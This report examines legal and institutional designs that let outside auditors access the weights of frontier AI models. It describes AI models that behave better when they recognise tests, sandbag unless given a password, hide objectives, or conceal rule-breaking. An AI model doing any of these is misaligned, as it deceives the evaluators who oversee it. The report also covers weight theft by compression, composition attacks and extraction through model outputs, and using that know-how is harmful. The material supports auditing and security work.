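# How outside auditors could be given access to the weights of AI models: legal and institutional designs

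## What weight-level access means

An AI audit is an examination of an AI model, or of the company that trains it, by an outside person or organisation that then reports a judgement. The models discussed here are the large general-purpose ones from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These developers let customers use their models over the internet but keep secret the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights and knows the architecture, meaning the plan of which numbers multiply which, can run the model on their own machines, and the developer has no practical way to take it back.

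Keeping the weights secret limits what an auditor can learn about a model. An auditor who can only send the model inputs and read its outputs has black-box access, which reveals something about the model. But many ways of examining what a model has learned require the weights, or the numbers the model computes with them, and black-box access provides neither. Weight-level access is the ability to run such analyses. An auditor can have it without holding a copy of the weights, and most of the legal and institutional designs for outside access depend on this.

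### A model with six weights

Suppose a model has one job, which is to decide whether to refuse a request. It takes two inputs. The first, d, is 1 if the request is dangerous and 0 if it is harmless. The second, t, is 1 if the wording resembles a safety test and 0 if it resembles ordinary use. The model computes two intermediate numbers, a and b, and then a score:

```
a = 1·d
b = max(0, 1·d + 1·t − 1)
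score = 1·a + 2·b
```

The model refuses when the score is 2 or more. Its weights are six numbers: the 1 in the first line, the 1, 1 and −1 in the second, and the 1 and 2 in the third. Training determines these numbers, and they stay the same for every request. The activations are a and b, which the model computes anew for each request.

| Request | d | t | a | b | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
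| Dangerous, reads like a test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | refuses |
| Dangerous, reads like ordinary use | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | complies |
| Harmless, reads like a test | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | complies |
| Harmless, reads like ordinary use | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | complies |

This model has a nasty flaw: it refuses dangerous requests only when they look like a test.

A gradient measures how much a result changes when one number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For the dangerous request in ordinary wording, a is 1 and b is 0, so the gradient of the score is 1 with respect to the weight on a and 0 with respect to the weight on b. A developer who wants to repair the flaw therefore knows to change the weight on a. Raising it from 1 to 2 lifts the score to 2, and the model refuses. Training repeats this kind of adjustment a huge number of times over billions of weights. Auditors mostly want gradients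 so they can search efficiently for inputs that make a model fail.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. If last month's checkpoint has a 0 where the current model has a 2, then last month a dangerous request scored 1 whatever its wording. The auditor can conclude that the model became sensitive to tests after that checkpoint, and can look for the cause in the developer's training records for the weeks since.

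With black-box access, the auditor sees only the last column of the table. This hardly matters for the toy model, since the auditor can try all four possible requests. Real models accept any text. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can cover that many inputs, so testers rely on rules of thumb about which ones matter. If every dangerous request an auditor thinks of reads like a safety test, the toy model passes. An auditor who can read the second line of the formula finds the flaw without having to guess the right input.

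Nobody can understand a real model just by reading its weights like this, though. The equivalent of b in a large language model is probably an unlabeled pattern spread across many activations, so auditors who have the weights would still need to find it.

### Holding the weights and computing on them

Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access. White-box access gives the auditor everything, including the weights. Grey-box access covers a range of arrangements between black-box and white-box access that reveal some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. The most permissive of these is what they call "de facto white-box" access, which lets the auditor run any analysis on the model indirectly but not copy its weights.

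They also tabulate which auditing techniques each level permits. De facto white-box access allows gradient-based attacks, interpretability work and fine-tuning (further training on new examples). In the table, it differs from full white-box access only in that the auditor cannot copy the weights. If that is right, an auditor gives up very little by not possessing the model, and the developer avoids the one event it cannot undo. A developer can log a supervised analysis, refuse it or stop it halfway, but once a copy is on an auditor's server, its safety depends on the auditor's own security.

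A developer can give an auditor access to a model's weights in several ways. It can build a programming interface that lets the auditor run analyses on the model as well as ask it questions. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 was an early and narrow example, which let customers change a model's weights without seeing them. The developer can also give the auditor a mock model to work on freely, then run the auditor's finished code on the real one. Or the auditor can work in a secure room on the developer's premises. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes using protected hardware to pass analytical signals to the evaluator while keeping the raw weights hidden.

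The line is less clear than the table suggests, because some results reveal weights. In the toy model, an auditor who can see that b equals 1 and contributes 2 to the score can infer that its weight is 2. More generally, Casper and colleagues say that the products of weights and activations may be enough to reconstruct the weights, whereas handing over a small subset of the weights is unlikely to do much harm. A rule that no weights may leave the building is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to protect the model, and somebody has to check what each analysis returns. Casper and colleagues also call designing an interface that is flexible, comprehensive and secure all at once an open research problem.

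Submitting code to the developer has a drawback for the auditor too. Unlike an auditor who holds a copy of the weights, one who submits code has to trust the developer about which model the analysis ran on, or find some way of checking.

### What an interpretability audit does

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. An interpretability audit applies the methods of that research to a stated question about a particular model. One good question, suggested by the flaw in the toy model, is whether the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use and behaves better in tests as a result.

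If a model can tell when it is being tested, much of the other evidence about it becomes less reliable. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that tests models for deception, warns that a model able to recognise a test and deceive its evaluators could look benign throughout testing and act differently once in use. Asking the model whether it recognises a test is a poor way to find out. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) explains that a question such as "Does this look like a test?" itself suggests a test, and that a model's account of its own reasoning does not always match the computation behind its answer.

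Reading a model's written reasoning is less helpful than it used to be. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the journalist Jacek Krywko describes an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks fixed and varied who the user appeared to be. When the user appeared to work at an AI company, models tended to answer more cautiously, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer ones no longer do.

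With weight-level access the auditor could go about it roughly as follows. Collect a thousand prompts from known safety tests and a thousand from ordinary use, matched as closely as possible for topic and length. Run the model on each and record the activations at some stage of the computation. Then fit a probe, which is a simple classifier, on half of the recordings, and see how well it sorts the other half. Guessing would get 50% right. If the probe gets 95%, the activations carry information about which prompts are tests. (The matching matters: if all the tests are short, the probe may have learned nothing but length.)

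A good probe result shows that the information is present in the model, but the auditor has to intervene to show that the model's behaviour depends on it. In the toy model, the auditor forces b to 0 during a dangerous, test-like request. The score drops from 3 to 1 and the refusal disappears, so the refusal depended on b. In a real model, the auditor would suppress the pattern that the probe found and count how often refusals turn into compliance. This requires permission to change activations as well as read them, which an access agreement that mentions only "viewing" internals would rule out.

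A failed probe is also informative. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. If no classifier can tell from the model's internal representations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against political pandering than any number of transcripts in which the model behaves well. The strength of this evidence depends on how thoroughly the auditor searched, since a more elaborate classifier may find a pattern that a simple one misses. Casper and colleagues describe these methods as imperfect and still under development.

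### Who takes part, and what any design has to solve

An access arrangement needs a developer, an auditor, a vetting body that decides which auditors and projects to admit, and a host that runs the room or computer system where the work happens. A regulator may also impose legal duties and penalties on all of them. One organisation can fill several of these roles. Under the terms set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI is the vetting body and host as well as the developer. It approves individual Transluce staff members, decides on any request for more access, and provides the devices and the workspace.

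*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), a proposal by several dozen researchers, includes "deep, secure access to non-public information" in its definition of an audit. Access that is both deep and secure is hard to get, and four problems come up in every design.

Auditors need more than the weights to make good use of them. Fine-tuning a large model takes code and settings that its developer may have spent weeks or months working out, and an auditor without them has to work them out again. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, makes a similar point about documents. He says an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as an auditor with none, and that auditors primarily need access to people.

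Weight-level access also creates a security risk. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring, and Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. The public bears part of that risk, so developers have reasons beyond commercial self-interest to be cautious about weights.

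Intellectual property is a separate problem, because an auditor can give away valuable secrets without touching the weights. Competitors would gain a great deal from knowing how a company trains its models and how much computing power it uses. When the nonprofit evaluator METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Some developers do allow access to model internals: in November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the interpretability company Goodfire analyse those of its models. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* is therefore now too strong in saying that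 model providers will not grant any access to internal computations for fear of exposing trade secrets, though this may still hold for auditors whom the developer did not choose.

The last problem is conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. That covers the obvious case, but it is harder to write a rule against friendliness. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, told Krywko that seating auditors among a company's employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Yet an auditor on the premises is easier to supervise and can talk to the staff, so the best arrangement for security and usefulness may be the worst for independence. Developers also have a conflict of interest, since a company that picks its auditor can look for a lenient one.

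Three solutions to similar problems in other fields serve as models for AI. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a public authority vets researchers and can require the largest online platforms to give them data. Some drug companies let an independent panel decide which researchers may analyse their clinical trial data. Many statistical offices let approved researchers study confidential records inside a controlled environment, where staff check all results before they leave.

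### Where things stand in December 2026

Most outside testing of AI models has gone through external interfaces. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most third-party assessments relied on public information and publicly accessible products. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that until recently outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. The first placements inside developers began in the autumn. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access", and on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) considered the OpenAI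 scheme much narrower than the company had promised. Little of this is plainly weight-level access. According to OpenAI text quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, METR will sample from checkpoints of a large training run. This is black-box access, though to models that outsiders normally never see. Goodfire's analysis of model internals is the clearest exception, but its findings go primarily to OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz says it looks a lot like contract work.

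## Deciding how much access an audit needs

Google told the European Union in 2021, during the drafting of the AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as checking inputs against outputs. In 2024, Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated and argued the opposite. They noted that even black-box attacks often depend on access to another model's internals. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a gradient-based search on an openly available model, then trying the result on the closed one. They also argued that black-box tests can only show that a failure exists, by finding an input that triggers it. An auditor who wants evidence that a failure is absent has to understand something about the model's computation.

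The 2024 argument, however, rested on a survey of techniques rather than direct comparisons of auditors with different kinds of access. Researchers have since run several such comparisons, and white-box methods have done worse than the argument would suggest. Auditors can also be given many levels of access between chatting with a model and holding a copy of its weights.

### Nine steps of access

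| Access | What the auditor can do | Methods it opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Send inputs and read the answers | Test sets, manual attacks |
| Raw reasoning text | Read everything the model writes before it answers | Looking for stated motives |
| Output probabilities | See how likely each possible next word was | Measuring rare behaviour |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Drawing out hidden abilities |
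| Reading activations | Record the intermediate numbers | Linear probes, sparse autoencoders |
| Changing activations | Overwrite those numbers while the model runs | Steering |
| Gradients | Measure how small changes affect a result | Circuit tracing, gradient-based attacks |
| Comparing checkpoints | Analyse the internals of several saved versions | Weight comparison |
| A copy of the weights | Do all of this on the auditor's own machines | No new method |

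The levels of access are ordered roughly from those that reveal least about the model to those that reveal most. Some of the early steps help an auditor more than they appear to. For example, if a model has a one in a thousand chance of starting its answer to some request with "Sure", an auditor who can only sample answers will need about a thousand tries to see it once, whereas an auditor who can see output probabilities can read that chance from a single try.

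The steps are not strictly nested. A developer can offer fine-tuning without revealing activations, and an auditor can question an old checkpoint with only output access. Researchers also disagree about how to group the steps. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, but Casper and colleagues' table permits fine-tuning only from de facto white-box access upwards. Charnock and colleagues class gradients as white-box, while *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) classes two gradient methods as grey-box. A contract should therefore list the permitted operations, because a promise of "grey-box access" guarantees the auditor very little.

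### What each method needs

A linear probe, the simple classifier described earlier, needs only permission to read activations.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents each set of activations as a short list of active "features" from a very large set. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, and another AI model usually labels them. This method also requires only reading activations, but training the autoencoder takes an enormous number of them, so an auditor will usually want to use one the developer has already trained.

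Steering means adding a fixed pattern to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built an "honesty" pattern from the difference between a model's activations on honest and dishonest replies, then added it at every position in the text. Auditors can steer a model only if they are allowed to change its activations.

Circuit tracing follows an answer back through the model's intermediate features to the input and maps which parts contributed. The common version estimates each contribution with gradients. Path patching, an older, related method, doesn't need gradients because it swaps activations along one route through the model and measures how the output changes.

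Fine-tuning can draw out an ability that a model has but does not show. The auditor trains the model on a handful of correct solutions, perhaps only one, and retests it. A single example is too little to teach a hard skill from scratch, so a big jump in the score suggests the skill was already there. The auditor needs a fine-tuning interface that does not filter the training examples, but does not need to see the model's internals.

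Weight comparison subtracts one checkpoint's weights from another's. The result is easy to interpret in the toy model, but in a real model the differences are spread over billions of numbers, and comparing the two checkpoints' activations on the same text may be easier. Sheshadri and colleagues describe work by Minder and colleagues (2025) in which an AI agent used differences in activations to infer what a model had been fine-tuned on more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. The auditor needs both checkpoints, but the subtraction can run on the developer's computers.

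None of these methods requires the auditor to take a copy away. Having a copy mainly lets the auditor be certain which model is being tested and hide the tests from the developer.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model and another tries to find it without being told what it is. In an early example, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting errors in how its answers were scored, and trained it to conceal this. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four blinded teams found the objective. That result is encouraging but weak evidence for weight-level access. One technique introduced in that work, getting the model to write the user's side of the conversation, does not use the model's internals. The game also included no models without a planted flaw, so it could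 not show how often the teams would have raised a false alarm.

The UK AI Security Institute added innocent models, and the auditors did badly. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is when a model hides what it can do during an evaluation. A red team prepared five models. Two of them were sandbaggers:

- Cedar was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate its 8-billion-parameter sibling on everything unless the prompt began with a meaningless password.
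- Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the description of its tools was indented by the usual four spaces instead of two.

The other three were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd behaviors, such as frequent use of double negatives, to attract suspicion. The third, Yew, was a copy of the small Llama model with added layers that did nothing.

The blue team of three or four people first had 160 person-hours to work with transcripts, prompts and probes, but could not train the models or use gradients. It classified one of the five models correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for every harmless model, and said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar."

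The blue team had trained the probes on activations recorded while each model pretended to be an honest or a dishonest character. The probes had in fact pointed to Cedar, giving it high deception scores across many tasks. But the double negatives set off the same probes in a harmless model, and the team did not trust them enough to overrule the transcripts. The conditions were fairly favorable to the probes, since the rules barred the red team from training its models to defeat such detectors.

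The blue team then got 80 more person-hours and permission to fine-tune. When it trained the models on one correct solution at a time, Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team raised its estimate that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. It also became less suspicious of one harmless model. However, it ran out of time before trying the hacking challenges, and it lowered its estimate for Oak, which it had correctly suspected, from 93% to 49%. The final result was two out of five. Later analysis showed that training Oak on one hacking example would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points. Fine-tuning also caused false alarms, such as when a harmless model gained 10 points on a science test.

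OpenAI had already sold ordinary customers a restricted form of the access that was most useful in this game, for GPT-3.5. The game had one blue team and five models, which is too few to establish a detection rate. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models with artificial passwords may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without being deliberately trained to.

### Benchmarks with AI auditors

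Human teams are expensive and cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. They trained 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours (such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russian interests), two methods of training in the behaviour, and two methods of teaching the model not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any of them was right.

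With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%, and it was a black-box one: a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as raw text without the usual chat format. Two similar tools scored 53.2% and 51.6%. (An auditor would still have to ask for these, since a normal chat product does not let users remove the format or write the first words of the model's reply.)

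The white-box tools helped on the easiest group of models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made the agent slightly worse on models that had been trained harder not to confess. Honesty steering was harmful overall, with 22.3% success, because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent investigated those faults. Sparse autoencoders clearly helped in one case, a model hostile to AI regulation, by surfacing features about governance that helped the agent decide where to look. They raised its successes from 1 run in 16 to 8, compared with 15 for two of the black-box tools.

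Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a better investigator might get more out of the same readings. In one case, the planted flaw was cheating on coding tests. The autoencoder surfaced closely related features, about the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

Other experiments help explain when black-box methods are enough. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that black-box success depended heavily on whether the model mentioned its planted bias in its written reasoning (correlation 0.79). In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled this directly. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as approving a request when logging is off and risk is above 70. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a confident false explanation, and the rest learned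 no explanation. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box method. When they were false or missing, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, but sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that gradients track which facts drive the decision, while the other tools mostly detect which facts are in the prompt.

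All of these flaws were planted, which may make the internal methods look better than they are, since narrow fine-tuning tends to leave readable traces. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked at behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the Gemma model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two parameters were called "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" cut the errors to 1 in 30. An agent had to predict whether edits like this one would change the model's behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with one of three tools that read activations.

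None of the tools helped. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and it did not change after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to optimise the setup, so a weak investigator is not a good explanation. The tools' output usually included both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but for one tool it included a causal link between the two in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agent steer the model by changing its activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict. Their result is therefore evidence against the usefulness of read-only access, but it does not show whether steering would help.

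### Is interpretability too immature to justify the risk?

A developer could cite this evidence to refuse access to activations and gradients. Such access gives a dishonest or careless auditor more ways to reconstruct the model or leak secrets about it. The tools that rely on it add a few percentage points in the laboratory, sometimes mislead their users, and have not beaten well-designed prompting. On this view, auditors should get better black-box access and more time now, and access to the internals when the methods work.

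But developers already rely on these methods in their own safety reports. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the alignment chapter in the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic regularly found internal representations of concealment and rule violation during such actions, even when the model's written reasoning gave no sign of them. *Overview*, from the same set of summaries, reports that positive emotions make the model act more impulsively.

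Outsiders cannot check any of these statements from outputs. The reply to the immaturity argument holds even if the methods are unreliable, because a developer's conclusions from them would then need more checking. The benchmarks suggest that black-box auditing is weakest in the cases where the written reasoning looked clean.

This reply is limited because Anthropic chose what to examine and report, and because nobody planted the concealment, so there is no known answer to check the findings against. A feature labelled "concealment" might respond to stories about concealment as well as to the act. The system cards are good grounds for letting an auditor repeat particular analyses with the developer's own tools, including on examples the developer did not pick, but much weaker grounds for giving every auditor every kind of access.

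### Access levels and assurance levels

Two proposals from January 2026 sort audits into levels. Charnock and colleagues define theirs by what the developer provides:

- **AL1** combines black-box access with basic information about the model. It is more generous than it sounds, since it includes checkpoints, the raw reasoning text, a version without refusal training, and the ability to switch off safety filters. They suggest it for minor updates and low-risk models.
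- **AL2** adds output probabilities, unfiltered fine-tuning and more detail on the developer's own evaluations. It suits a significant jump in capabilities, and they consider it clearly within reach for developers today.
- **AL3** adds full access to activations and gradients, custom training objectives, and internal reports. It suits models whose release depends on the audit's result.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2 and longer at AL3. Apollo Research and the UK institute got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues class reading activations as grey-box but leave it out of their list for AL2, so an auditor who wants to run a single linear probe has to ask for AL3.

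The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues describe how far a reader can trust an audit's conclusion about the whole company. Access to the model is only one of the factors that determine the level.

| Level | Model access | Duration | Rough cost | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box, plus reasoning text and output scores | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
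| AAL-2 | Grey-box, several systems | Months | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3 | White-box, all models | Years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | White-box, plus checks on hardware and records | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods unknown to the designers |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 if investment began soon, and AAL-4 late that year.

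This scheme addresses a problem that no amount of access to one model can fix. An auditor could examine a flagship model completely and still miss a riskier internal version with fewer safeguards. To check a claim about the company, an auditor may do better to spend additional money on interviews and computing records than on analyzing gradients. Interviews are not much use, though, for checking a claim about one model's internal computation.

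### A rule for choosing

An auditor should ask for the lowest level of access that lets it tell a true answer from a false one. The method it uses should already have done this on models where the answer is known.

The first half of the rule settles many cases quickly. To show that a model will help with a cyberattack, an auditor needs only its outputs, because one transcript of it helping is enough. To show that the model could not help even with its safeguards removed, the auditor needs to be able to fine-tune it, because refusal and inability can look the same from outside. To check a developer's claim that a flaw arose during a particular month of training, the auditor needs checkpoints from before and after that month. To check a claim that a model behaves well because it recognises tests, the auditor needs to read and change its activations, but still does not need a copy of the weights.

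Before asking for activations, auditors should test the proposed method on open models with planted flaws and on harmless models that behave oddly, and report both the hits and the false alarms. If the method cannot distinguish the two groups, the auditor should pick another method or make a narrower claim, because deeper access to the real model will mostly lead to arguments about what the readings mean.

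The agreement also needs a way to expand the auditor's access, because nobody knows in advance which results will be ambiguous. It could start with access to outputs, reasoning text and fine-tuning, and commit the developer to allowing further named operations if specified results appear, such as a large jump in score after one training example. The blue team in the sandbagging game would also have needed the agreement to guarantee enough time to run the test on every task that mattered.

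## What can be stolen or leaked

The test-recognition audit described earlier uses 2,000 prompts, half of them from ordinary use. Before agreeing to it, the developer should list what the auditor could take, by accident or on purpose, and how small a damaging leak could be. Size matters because a limit on how much data can leave the building protects a huge file well but does not protect a one-line secret.

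| What is at risk | How this audit exposes it | Smallest leak that does serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The auditor's code runs on machines that hold them | A large part of the file |
| Architecture and training methods | Recordings show the model's dimensions, and staff explain the rest | A sentence |
| Customer data | The ordinary prompts may be real conversations | One message |
| Dangerous findings | The auditor learns how to switch off refusals | A paragraph |

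*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts at least one irreversible leak of the weights of a model that was then among the best in the world, and arguably a second. In 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and a copy appeared on a public forum within about a week. The arguable case is a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive blamed the leak on an employee of an early-access customer. In both cases outsiders held copies of the weights, which auditors don't need if they work inside the developer's systems.

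Activations need the same protection as the messages that produced them. If an auditor can use a probe to read a user's politics from recorded activations, so can anyone else who obtains the recordings. A model may also have memorised personal information during training. Tlaie and Farrell list tests in which an evaluator tries to recover this information, and if a test succeeds, the evaluator then has a copy of it.

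Audit findings can be dangerous even when they contain no secrets about the model's design. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluator found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Until the developer fixes such a vulnerability, a short description of it is valuable to an attacker. Audits can also create new hazards. For example, an auditor who fine-tunes a model to see what it does without safeguards creates an unprotected version that somebody has to delete.

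### RAND's five security levels

How much protection the weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Resources behind one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
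| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

For security level 3 (SL3), RAND suggests that at most 100 people be allowed to run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. RAND notes that popular interpretability software fails these conditions because it gives users full access to the weights.

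RAND's SL4 never allows third parties access to the weights or to the protected setup around them. Taken literally, this rules out direct access for auditors, although they could still send code for the developer's staff to run. But RAND offers its lists of security measures as a guide and says they are not a standard, so a developer that cites SL4 to turn auditors away has chosen to follow it.

### Weight enclaves

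In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from the AI companies, wants developers to have that option by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

The draft calls for a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that hold the weights and run everything that needs direct access to them. Each enclave is in a single facility. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so that even an attacker who gets past every other defence unnoticed cannot remove the weights in a useful time. Two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and anyone without that clearance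 needs a constant escort, so an auditor could enter only with others present.

Thiergart and colleagues list interpretability, along with training and fine-tuning, among the kinds of work that belong inside an enclave. This is good for auditors in principle, since the draft standard treats interpretability as a normal use of the weights. But enclaves run only code that has been tested and cryptographically signed, and the draft bans interactive coding. Interpretability researchers usually run a few lines, look at a chart and decide what to try next. If testing and signing each script takes a working day, an investigation with forty such steps takes about two months.

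Signed tools with adjustable settings would help by letting the auditor choose the prompts, the layer (one of the model's successive stages of computation) and the method, while an approved program runs the analysis. However, operations that are harmless individually can be combined to steal a model. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight by its position, which someone could call repeatedly to copy the whole model. Thiergart and colleagues call such combinations "composition attacks", and they leave open whether the proposed defences are practical for work like interpretability.

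### How long a theft takes

The draft standard doesn't specify a number for the cap on outbound data. Developers are supposed to set it according to the size of the model. A hypothetical model with 100 layers and one trillion weights of one byte each can illustrate the effects of different caps. For every token (a word or piece of a word), each layer produces 16,384 activations of two bytes each.

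```
Weights:      1 trillion × 1 byte                      = 1 TB
Activations:  16,384 × 2 bytes × 100 layers            ≈ 3.3 MB per token
Probe:        16,384 × 2 bytes                         ≈ 33 KB
Autoencoder:  1 million × 2 × 16,384 × 2 bytes         ≈ 66 GB
```

The probe has one number for each activation it reads in a single layer. The sparse autoencoder also covers one layer, but it has a million features, and each feature needs 16,384 numbers to detect it and another 16,384 to write it back.

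If the audit's 2,000 prompts average 500 tokens, they contain a million tokens. Recording every activation would then produce 3.3 TB, more than three times the size of the weights.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 GB a day | At 10 MB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations for a million tokens | 3.3 TB | 9 years | 900 years |
| The weights | 1 TB | 1,000 days | 274 years |
| One sparse autoencoder | 66 GB | 66 days | 18 years |
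| One layer's activations at the last token of each prompt | 66 MB | 1.6 hours | 7 days |
| One probe | 33 KB | 3 seconds | 5 minutes |

The slower rate is realistic: one of RAND's examples of an output limit is 400 KB an hour, or 9.6 MB a day.

Auditors therefore have to run large analyses inside the enclave, but they can take small results out. This limits most audits only slightly. An auditor can record activations, train a probe and test it inside, then leave with the probe, the accuracy figures and a few charts. A dishonest auditor who filled the probe files with stolen weights would need about 30 million files to get the whole model out.

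Comparing the weights of two checkpoints produces a file as big as the model. Anyone who already had the older checkpoint could add that file to it and obtain the newer one, so the auditor should take out a summary of the changes instead.

### Smaller thefts

These times are too optimistic, because a thief doesn't need every byte. RAND advises developers to assume that an attacker will take only four bits per weight, since models still work decently at that precision. That would halve the hypothetical model to 500 GB. Part of a model may also be dangerous, so RAND recommends treating the effective size as at most a tenth of the file size.

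*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) supports this pessimism. Normal compression methods have to produce a model that runs quickly, but a thief can compress the weights further by accepting very slow decompression and repairing the damage with fine-tuning. If the compressed weights came to 100 GB, moving them out would take 100 days under a cap of 1 GB a day, but still 27 years under a cap of 10 MB a day.

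Some of RAND's example output limits look too generous for a model this small. One allows each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month, with at most 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled every account could take all 100 GB of the weights in two months. The SL5 list also allows 50 GB a month to leave an isolated network, although several people have to approve each transfer. A limit set as a percentage of the weights is safer than a fixed number. Under the SL4 suggestion of 5% a year, the model would probably be out of date before an attacker had taken all of it. Some experts RAND interviewed considered output limits extremely useful, while others said they would fail to stop thieves and would get in the way of legitimate work.

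Some information about a model also leaks through its answers. A language model's last step turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose there are two internal numbers, x and y, and the three scores are x, y and x + y. Someone who sees only the scores will soon notice that the third is always the sum of the first two, and can work out that there are only two internal numbers.

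In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20. This also revealed the models' width, which is the length of the list of numbers that the last layer takes as input. In the same month, Finlayson and colleagues used a similar method to estimate the width of GPT-3.5. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

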